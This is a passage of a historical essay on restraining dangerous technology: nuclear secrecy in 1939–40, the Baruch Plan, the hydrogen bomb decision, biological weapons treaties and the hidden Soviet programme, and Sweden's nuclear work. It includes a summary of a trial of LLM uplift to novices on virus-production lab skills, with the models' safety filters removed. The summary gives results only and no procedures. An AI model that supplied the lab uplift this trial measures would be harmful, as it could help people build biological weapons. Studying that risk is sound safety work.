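In 1939 a few physicists, led by the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard, tried to gain time of this kind by keeping their results out of print. In 1933 Szilard had realised that if a neutron, an uncharged particle from an atomic nucleus, could break up another nucleus and free two more neutrons, each of those could do the same. The resulting chain reaction would release enormous energy. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found secrecy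 alien to science.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he heard that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

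On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the fission work in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to him too, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable had arrived by March, when Joliot-Curie and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

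The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then talked Fermi into asking the journal to delay printing. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a full scheme. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

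Many of the people they asked agreed. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft offered support, and a fission group in Washington promised to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the attempt.

Joliot-Curie refused to withhold publication. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, attributes his refusal to a single letter that an American group had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the pact. Weart found more reasons. A news agency had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of earlier American work, so the secret seemed to be out already. Joliot-Curie also believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His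 team feared that others would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power, and they expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the pact, which was unprecedented. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible to them.

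On 7 April the French team sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. A chain reaction continues only if each fission causes at least one more. If fission releases two neutrons, as the Columbia group estimated, half of them must split another nucleus. With the French estimate, a quarter to a third would be enough. The true figure is about 2.5, but the French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government, and three German scientists to write to their own authorities. It may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

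Joliot-Curie's refusal alone was therefore enough to defeat the scheme, but it was not reckless. He and his colleagues thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the kind of bomb physicists then imagined.

### How the secrecy held in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard began by holding back his own paper, which contained calculations showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work. In a letter of 6 February 1940, he asked the editor of the *Physical Review* not to print it until Szilard released it by telegram (Szilard 1940). He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publication, since they had careers to make. A government committee on uranium did nothing about secrecy, and in April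 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

That spring the physicists withheld two other important results. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite, a form of carbon, suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but agreed when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, made the same request. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb.

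Then, on 15 June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had described. They had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin get a review system accepted. Weart dates Breit's initiative to about the beginning of June, although Smyth places his first proposal at a meeting in April. Breit asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee. The members circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and kept the others for a limited group of researchers. Breit promised that authors would eventually see their work in print, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

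Within a few weeks the committee had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, without government participation. The fall of France had changed opinions. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The task was also easier than in 1939, when it had required a promise from every laboratory in four countries. Breit could work through a few editors' offices, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through them.

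Breit's committee stopped publication but not research. Szilard himself had helped start the government's uranium work, which led to the Manhattan Project, so secrecy gave the Allies an advantage but did not prevent the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of studies that use atomic history to think about AI, summarises Katja Grace's conclusion that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best.

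The strongest argument for the secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Later in 1940 German physicists measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and got a figure that was much too high. They abandoned graphite and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

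The Germans made the error on their own, and American silence at most left it uncorrected. By some later accounts, the physicist Wilhelm Hanle told German army officials that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and they decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. Even with a graphite reactor, Germany would have had to produce and extract plutonium and design a weapon. Secrecy may have kept the Germans from building a cheaper reactor, but there is only weak evidence that it kept them from building a bomb.

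Withholding papers could also reveal the work it was meant to hide. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov reportedly searched foreign journals in early 1942, noticed that papers on fission had disappeared, and told Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The gap was easy to see. Time reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new, unclassified research. But the Soviet government also had spies, and Hatz describes work by Toby Ord on how they undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The missing papers probably added to Soviet suspicions, but Stalin would have learned of the project anyway.

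### The plan for an international agency

Once the bomb existed, withholding papers could no longer prevent it, so attention moved to controlling uranium and the plants that processed it. In January 1946 the American secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its consultants included David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. They completed the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

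They saw "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" in a ban backed only by inspectors, according to a passage quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. A country could mine uranium and run reactors for electricity, then use the same material for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) describes the alternative, a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Countries could run power plants on fuel the agency supplied.

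This was an ingenious answer to the problem of telling peaceful work from military work. Inspectors would not have to work out what a national uranium mine was for, because any national mine would break the agreement. In case the agreement collapsed, the consultants proposed spreading the agency's plants among countries, so that no country would be left with all of them. Part of the plan rested on their mistaken belief that the agency could treat nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a weapon.

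President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry and insisted that violators be punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. The consultants had avoided the subject of punishment so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the American energy department's information office. Baruch also made a survey of Soviet uranium resources one of the first steps, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secrets while the United States still had its bombs and gave up little.

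Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed taking the steps in the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, though only the United States had any. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. As in the two-player game described earlier, each side feared holding back while the other went ahead, so each proposed an order that put the risk on the other.

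The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions amounted to a veto, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch's insistence on removing the formal veto had probably gained him nothing, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

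A more generous American offer might not have succeeded either. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. By mid-1946 American officials had given up hope and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets were too, and they also wanted information about the American programme. Documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Neither country paused its work during the talks. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

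### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials, including Teller and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". In this weapon a fission explosion would ignite deuterium, whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Because deuterium is cheap and designers could always add more of it, the size of the explosion had no obvious limit.

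The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under Oppenheimer, which met on 29 and 30 October. The eight members present all opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, though they gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. They recommended more nuclear bombs for battlefield use and supported research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient. They wanted to give up only the hydrogen bomb, and they knew of no peaceful use for it, so abstaining would not have meant losing any cures or cheap electricity.

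The members disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment and wrote, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." They hoped to set an example, but their case did not depend on the Soviet Union following it. They argued that if the Soviets built and used the weapon, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs. In 1954 a lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether this passage opposed only a crash programme. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he answered, "No. It opposed the program."

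Fermi and the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. The committee's main report said their commitment depended on the Soviet response. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would very probably detect a test from a distance, and the committee had said that nobody could be confident a design worked without exploding it. Fermi, who had dismissed Szilard's call for secrecy in 1939, later described his position as an attempt to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

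Truman never considered this proposal. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked for advice from the secretary of defence, Lilienthal, and Acheson, who was by then secretary of state. Their staff did not study a matching pledge, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their proposal. Acheson could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint, and Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting it. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, they nodded, and he said the United States had no choice. He announced the decision that day.

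### Whether Stalin would have held back

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought the Soviet Union would have pursued it even if the United States had held back. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, already understood the weapon's potential, and that they would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it. Sakharov knew the programme from inside, but he could only infer how Stalin would have responded. Bundy also found no sign of Soviet hesitation, though he had little evidence from Soviet accounts.

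Sakharov's judgement is a strong objection to the hope that Stalin would follow an American example, but a weaker objection to the case for waiting. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a pledge. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and asked what the United States would have lost. He compared the actual dates with two alternatives in which the Americans started a full programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953.

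| | Actual dates | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First large American hydrogen bomb test** | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| **First Soviet test using some fusion** | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| **First large Soviet hydrogen bomb test** | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

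The Soviet tests of August 1953 and November 1955 are easy to confuse. The first device used a large amount of fission fuel to ignite a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and York put its yield at a few hundred kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). In November 1952 the United States had already tested a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons and its first large hydrogen bomb, which yielded 10 megatons, or twenty times as much. The Soviets first tested a comparable design in November 1955, and it yielded a few megatons.

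In York's worst case, the United States would have tested a large hydrogen bomb at most about five months after the Soviet Union. He thought this gap would not have mattered, because turning a successful test into a large stockpile takes years and the United States had more production capacity. It could also have retaliated with its fission bombs in the meantime. In his most probable case, the United States would still have tested first. He thought the 1952 test had shown Soviet scientists that a better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* also questions whether the Soviets found the crucial design idea independently. If American work helped them, an American delay would have slowed them too.

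York's schedule assumes that the Americans would have found the same idea in time. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found it in 1951, during calculations for a fusion experiment that the government had added in response to the first Soviet atomic test. Without the crash programme, that experiment might not have taken place. York argued that research on boosted fission weapons, better computers and greater political support after August 1953 would have made up for the late start. This is plausible, but nobody can reliably say when the discovery would have come without the programme.

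A pledge would also have had to define what it banned. The Soviet device tested in August 1953 used fusion, but so did the boosted bombs that the General Advisory Committee wanted to develop. American instruments could have detected the explosion, and York thought analysts would have recognised the fusion immediately, but the Soviet government could still have called the device a boosted fission bomb. A limit on the size of explosions might have been easier to enforce, though the 500-kiloton American bomb suggests that the limit would have had to be high.

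Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought Truman chose correctly between the options he was given. In his view, a president who had stayed out of the race alone could not have politically survived an apparent Soviet breakthrough, even a militarily unimportant one. Offering Stalin an agreement would have carried much less of this risk. If Stalin had refused, Truman could have gone ahead after a short delay, with a public explanation. If Stalin had signed and cheated, the United States would have faced something like York's alternatives. The theoretical work could have continued throughout.

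York gave American restraint much less than an even chance of success, but the possible gain was large. He thought a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, both of whom took arms limitation more seriously than their predecessors. Stalin died in March 1953, so restraint could have been useful without changing his mind if it had slowed Soviet work on the large bomb until after his death.

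The United States had to offer a ban on hydrogen bomb tests before the first large test, because a ban could not keep the weapon from countries that had already shown that it worked. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, saw this in early 1952 and raised his concern with Acheson. By then the programme had so much technical success and political support that Acheson did not try to change it, and nobody asked Truman to postpone the November test to seek an agreement.

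## Biological weapons: renounced, banned and then built in secret

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon declared that the United States would unilaterally renounce lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limit its biological weapons work to defence. Joy called this a "shining example" of relinquishment, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history.

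### What the United States gave up

The American biological weapons programme dated from the Second World War, but before 1969 hardly anyone in the White House had looked at it closely. Nixon noted in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that chemical and biological policy had not been fully reviewed in over 15 years. By then the subject had become an embarrassment. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, asked for a review in the spring of 1969, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, organised it.

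Most of the advice favoured stopping. A panel of the president's science advisers recommended ending offensive work and destroying the stocks. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Kissinger, argued that germ weapons added almost nothing to a nuclear power's strength, but that developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Joy later attributed similar reasoning to the government, so his account of the motive was at least partly right. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind, but Laird did not support them.

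Many officers thought the weapons were of little use anyway. Infections take days to develop, the weather can ruin an attack, and a disease may spread to the attacker's own troops. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled asking him whether the United States should keep some germ weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

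Those doubts were about the weapons' usefulness, since by 1969 their designers had largely got them to work. In *Biological warfare*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of a history by Ed Regis, the arms-control scholar Jonathan Tucker observed that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of effort had paid off. The United States therefore gave up a real capability, but one it could easily do without, whereas the companies Joy hoped to restrain had no comparable alternative to fall back on.

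The renunciation was also narrow. The United States kept its chemical weapons, promising only that it would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones, and it continued to use tear gas and herbicides. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the classified order behind the announcement, allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. In it, Kissinger told a committee of under-secretaries to review biological research every year.

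Officials soon found that the policy did not clearly cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Because toxins do not reproduce or spread from person to person, the army could argue that they were chemicals. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins too, including those made without using any organism. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years, but a Central Intelligence Agency officer kept a small store of toxin in defiance of the order, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. The amount was too small to matter in a war, but the case shows that even a government sincerely closing its own programme could fail to find everything.

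### What the 1972 convention forbids

Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and Nixon backed the British draft. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It now has 189 member states, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026).

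Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents in war. The convention defines what is forbidden by its purpose instead of listing organisms, an approach lawyers call a general-purpose criterion. The same culture may therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory. This wording covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, but legality depends partly on intention, which an inspector cannot see.

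The ban does not mention research. A state may study dangerous diseases to treat them, and may keep small amounts of an agent to test vaccines, protective clothing or detectors. Defence can also require some understanding of how an attack would work. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live agent, to learn how to protect against it. American officials considered this legal. Some arms-control specialists disagreed, because the convention bans weapons designed for hostile use and states no exception for copies built for defence. If inspectors had found a similar device in a Russian laboratory, the American government would probably have called it evidence of a weapons programme.

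The convention created no inspectorate. The British draft would have let the United Nations secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but negotiators dropped the provision. The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors. Western governments thought inspections would fail anyway, because a small laboratory or an ordinary vaccine plant could hide forbidden work, and inspectors would have no equivalent of enriched uranium to count. These governments accepted a treaty they could not verify partly because they thought the weapons had little military value, a view that had also made it easier for the United States to renounce them.

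A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Since 1987 members have also exchanged yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many do not submit them and no one has the authority to verify them.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Within about two years of signing the convention, its leaders approved a large expansion and placed much of it under Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. Estimates for the entire programme, including military and agricultural institutes, reach about 60,000. These numbers rely heavily on defectors'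 recollections and include many people who did support work or ordinary civilian research.

Biopreparat also made real vaccines and medicines, so its staff could answer many questions about their equipment truthfully. Scientists had their own reasons to support the programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly persuaded the Soviet leadership that military money could help the country catch up with the West in molecular biology, a field that politics had badly damaged in the Soviet Union.

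According to Alibek, he and his colleagues believed that the United States had never really stopped developing biological weapons, so its renunciation did not reassure them. Sakharov expected a halt to the hydrogen bomb to fail with Stalin in much the same way. American deception may have contributed to Soviet suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. It is hard to know how much difference this made, since Soviet leaders also had institutional and military reasons to go ahead, and Alibek had an interest in explaining his own conduct.

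In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter with Moscow in 1980, but they could not send anyone to investigate. In the late 1980s Meselson, by then a leading independent expert on the case, heard Soviet doctors present the official account and found it plausible.

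Meselson changed his mind after investigating in person. In 1992 and 1993 he and a team of American and Russian scientists interviewed survivors and relatives to find out where the victims had been during the day in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the military laboratory, whereas contaminated meat should have produced cases wherever people had bought it. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along the strip on Monday 2 April.

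Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had meanwhile preserved tissue from the dead after the authorities removed hospital records. Their samples showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. Meselson and his colleagues published the map in *Science* in 1994 and concluded that the bacteria had escaped from the laboratory into the air. The evidence is very strong because the map, the wind and the tissue all support this explanation, and contaminated meat does not account for any of them. Collecting the evidence took 15 years and depended on the collapse of the Soviet state.

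### Defectors and failed inspections

Western intelligence agencies had suspected a Soviet programme without grasping its size. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the organisation. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Alibek, who helped host the visitors, later described how the staff had cleaned up and hidden evidence before the visit. The team still saw equipment and buildings that made little sense for civilian work, but the hosts denied everything.

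Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account of the programme. That year Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that it had continued in breach of the convention and ordered it to end. Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, also said publicly that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Some Russian officials later went back to blaming the deaths on contaminated meat.

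In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites, then work out arrangements for military ones. Teams visited civilian sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994, including plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The visits to Russia were supposed to settle doubts about a proven violator, but Russian officials insisted on equal access and used their own visits to raise suspicions about the West. The governments never agreed on rules for military laboratories, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. Outsiders have still not inspected the main Russian military biological institutes.

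An invented example shows why Pasechnik was more useful than a large inspectorate without a tip. Suppose a country has 1,000 laboratories, two of which are making weapons. Inspectors recognise a weapons laboratory 80% of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent one 5% of the time. If they visit all 1,000, they can expect to identify 1.6 guilty laboratories and falsely suspect about 50 others, so 3% of their suspicions would be correct. If a defector first narrows the list to ten sites that include both guilty ones, the expected number of false suspicions falls to 0.4, and 80% of the suspicions would be correct. The example also supports Joy's wish for scientists who would report violators, although Pasechnik did so only after leaving the country.

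Inspectors with enough power can sometimes uncover a secret programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave a United Nations commission broad rights to search Iraq, which had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The commission traced purchases that Iraq could not explain, which led Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had run an offensive programme. Getting this admission took four years, even though Iraq had been defeated and was under sanctions, and no major power would accept similar terms voluntarily.

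### The search for a way to check

The revelations led other governments to try to add inspections to the treaty. In 1992 and 1993 government experts assessed 21 possible measures and concluded that none would be enough on its own, but some combinations could help. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had a draft under which states would declare their most relevant facilities, an international body would visit some of them at random, and states could request an investigation of a suspected breach.

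The United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it in July 2001. American officials argued that a cheating country would leave its weapons work off the declarations or remove the evidence before a visit, while honest countries would expose commercial secrets and the weak points of their defences. Alibek's account of the 1991 visits supports the point about cheating. Supporters of the protocol replied that it was meant to make cheating harder and riskier, even if it could not guarantee detection. A large organisation such as Biopreparat would have had to omit dozens of sites from its declarations or keep their cover stories consistent through repeated visits. The supporters' argument was reasonable for a programme of that size but weak for a few people working in a single laboratory.

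No binding system has replaced the protocol. In 2022 the member states set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and verification returned to the agenda as one of seven subjects. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegations at the group's August 2026 session made progress on a body to follow scientific developments but remained deeply divided over transfers of materials and technology. Some states wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse transfers that might help make weapons. The group had only five negotiating days left to complete its recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

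The problem has also grown since 2001. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as risks that AI makes worse. With a broader remit, inspectors would have more legitimate activity to sort through, and more industries would have to agree.

Because there are no inspectors, governments publish accusations. The US State Department has stated in its annual compliance reports since 2021 that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive biological weapons programmes. Its *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) also covers China and Iran. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department dated a Chinese offensive programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s and said that nobody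 had verified its dismantling. China denies ever having had one. The public versions of these reports give few details of the underlying intelligence, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the department.

In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that the United States and NATO were violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune noted that he presented no documentary evidence. In 2022 Russia had used the treaty's formal complaint procedure to ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the request, and the council rejected it. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* acknowledged that the United Nations had said in March 2022 that it had no information about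 a violation by either country. But Moscow was still complaining about the laboratories in 2026. An inspectorate that both sides accepted could have examined such claims and either confirmed a violation or made a baseless accusation harder to repeat.

### Whether knowledge alone is enough

The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, whereas Joy feared a lone attacker. But Biopreparat's size does not by itself show how many people it takes to make a weapon, because the Soviet Union wanted an industry that could supply a world war. Smaller programmes are better evidence of how many are needed.

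In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the 2014 book on which Clancy drew, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared Soviet and American work with smaller efforts, including those of Iraq and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She emphasised tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. A scientist may follow published instructions and fail because of a detail the author did not notice or think worth mentioning. Even within the Soviet programme, moving an established process to a new plant in Kazakhstan took years, although the plant received written instructions and experienced staff.

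Organisation mattered as well. Weapons work involves several specialities, so people have to share results and correct one another's mistakes over a long period. Secrecy makes this harder by limiting whom they can ask. Aum had money, university-trained scientists and several years without effective police attention, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It then turned to chemical weapons and killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum's biological failure is a serious counterexample to the idea that motivation and published science were enough in the 1990s, although a single failure proves little about the next group, and Aum made poor decisions that others might avoid.

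Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish the source of the anthrax. If the bureau was right, one person was able to carry out a deadly biological attack, but unlike Joy's "knowledge-enabled" attacker, Ivins had decades of experience and access to a government laboratory doing work the convention allows.

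AI could weaken the barrier by giving an inexperienced person some of the advice an expert colleague would provide. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory rather than with written questions. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked separately on five tasks representing skills needed to produce a virus. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

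The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further before failing, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that watching someone do a task conveys things that text does not.

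With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight disadvantage, to 2.62, a substantial benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

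One finding counts against the tacit-knowledge argument. More than half of the novices without AI completed a task that experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some skills that biologists consider hard to teach may therefore be easier to pick up than they think, but the low completion rate on the three central tasks shows that the whole sequence remained difficult.

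The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks without having to combine them. But it may also understate how much AI can help, since participants had only eight weeks and four hours of AI training, and newer models have replaced the ones they used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They also suggest that experts may gain more from AI than beginners, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. A trial of novices cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks a skill that a colleague would otherwise supply. A small group of such biologists would be closer to the threat that Joy described.

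## Nuclear and chemical weapons given up under inspection

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them then, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

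The gap between the forecast and the outcome is encouraging, but part of it comes from how people counted. Forecasters of the time started from the countries that could build a bomb, and several of those never seriously tried. Maas's total includes programmes that states only considered. Other states stopped under pressure, as Taiwan and South Korea did when the United States, which both relied on for defence, insisted.

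The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep theirs. Every other member promised never to acquire one and to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, they got promises of help with nuclear power and negotiations towards disarmament.

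### Sweden stops before a bomb

Sweden's armed forces asked their research institute to study atomic weapons in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. By the mid-1950s the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, wanted them, and planners had in mind about 100 small weapons for use against a Soviet invasion. The civilian nuclear programme suited this aim because Sweden intended to run heavy-water reactors on its own uranium, so it could produce plutonium without a foreign supplier attaching conditions.

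The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander avoided a split by postponing the decision. In the late 1950s the government refused to fund weapons design but paid for "protection research", studies of how to defend the country against nuclear attack. Researchers need to know a good deal about how a weapon works to understand its effects, and the historian Thomas Jonter has shown that protection research covered much of what a designer would need. When a Swedish magazine reported this in 1985, a government inquiry replied that the work had stayed within the rules. The dispute resembles the later one over American copies of Soviet germ bombs.

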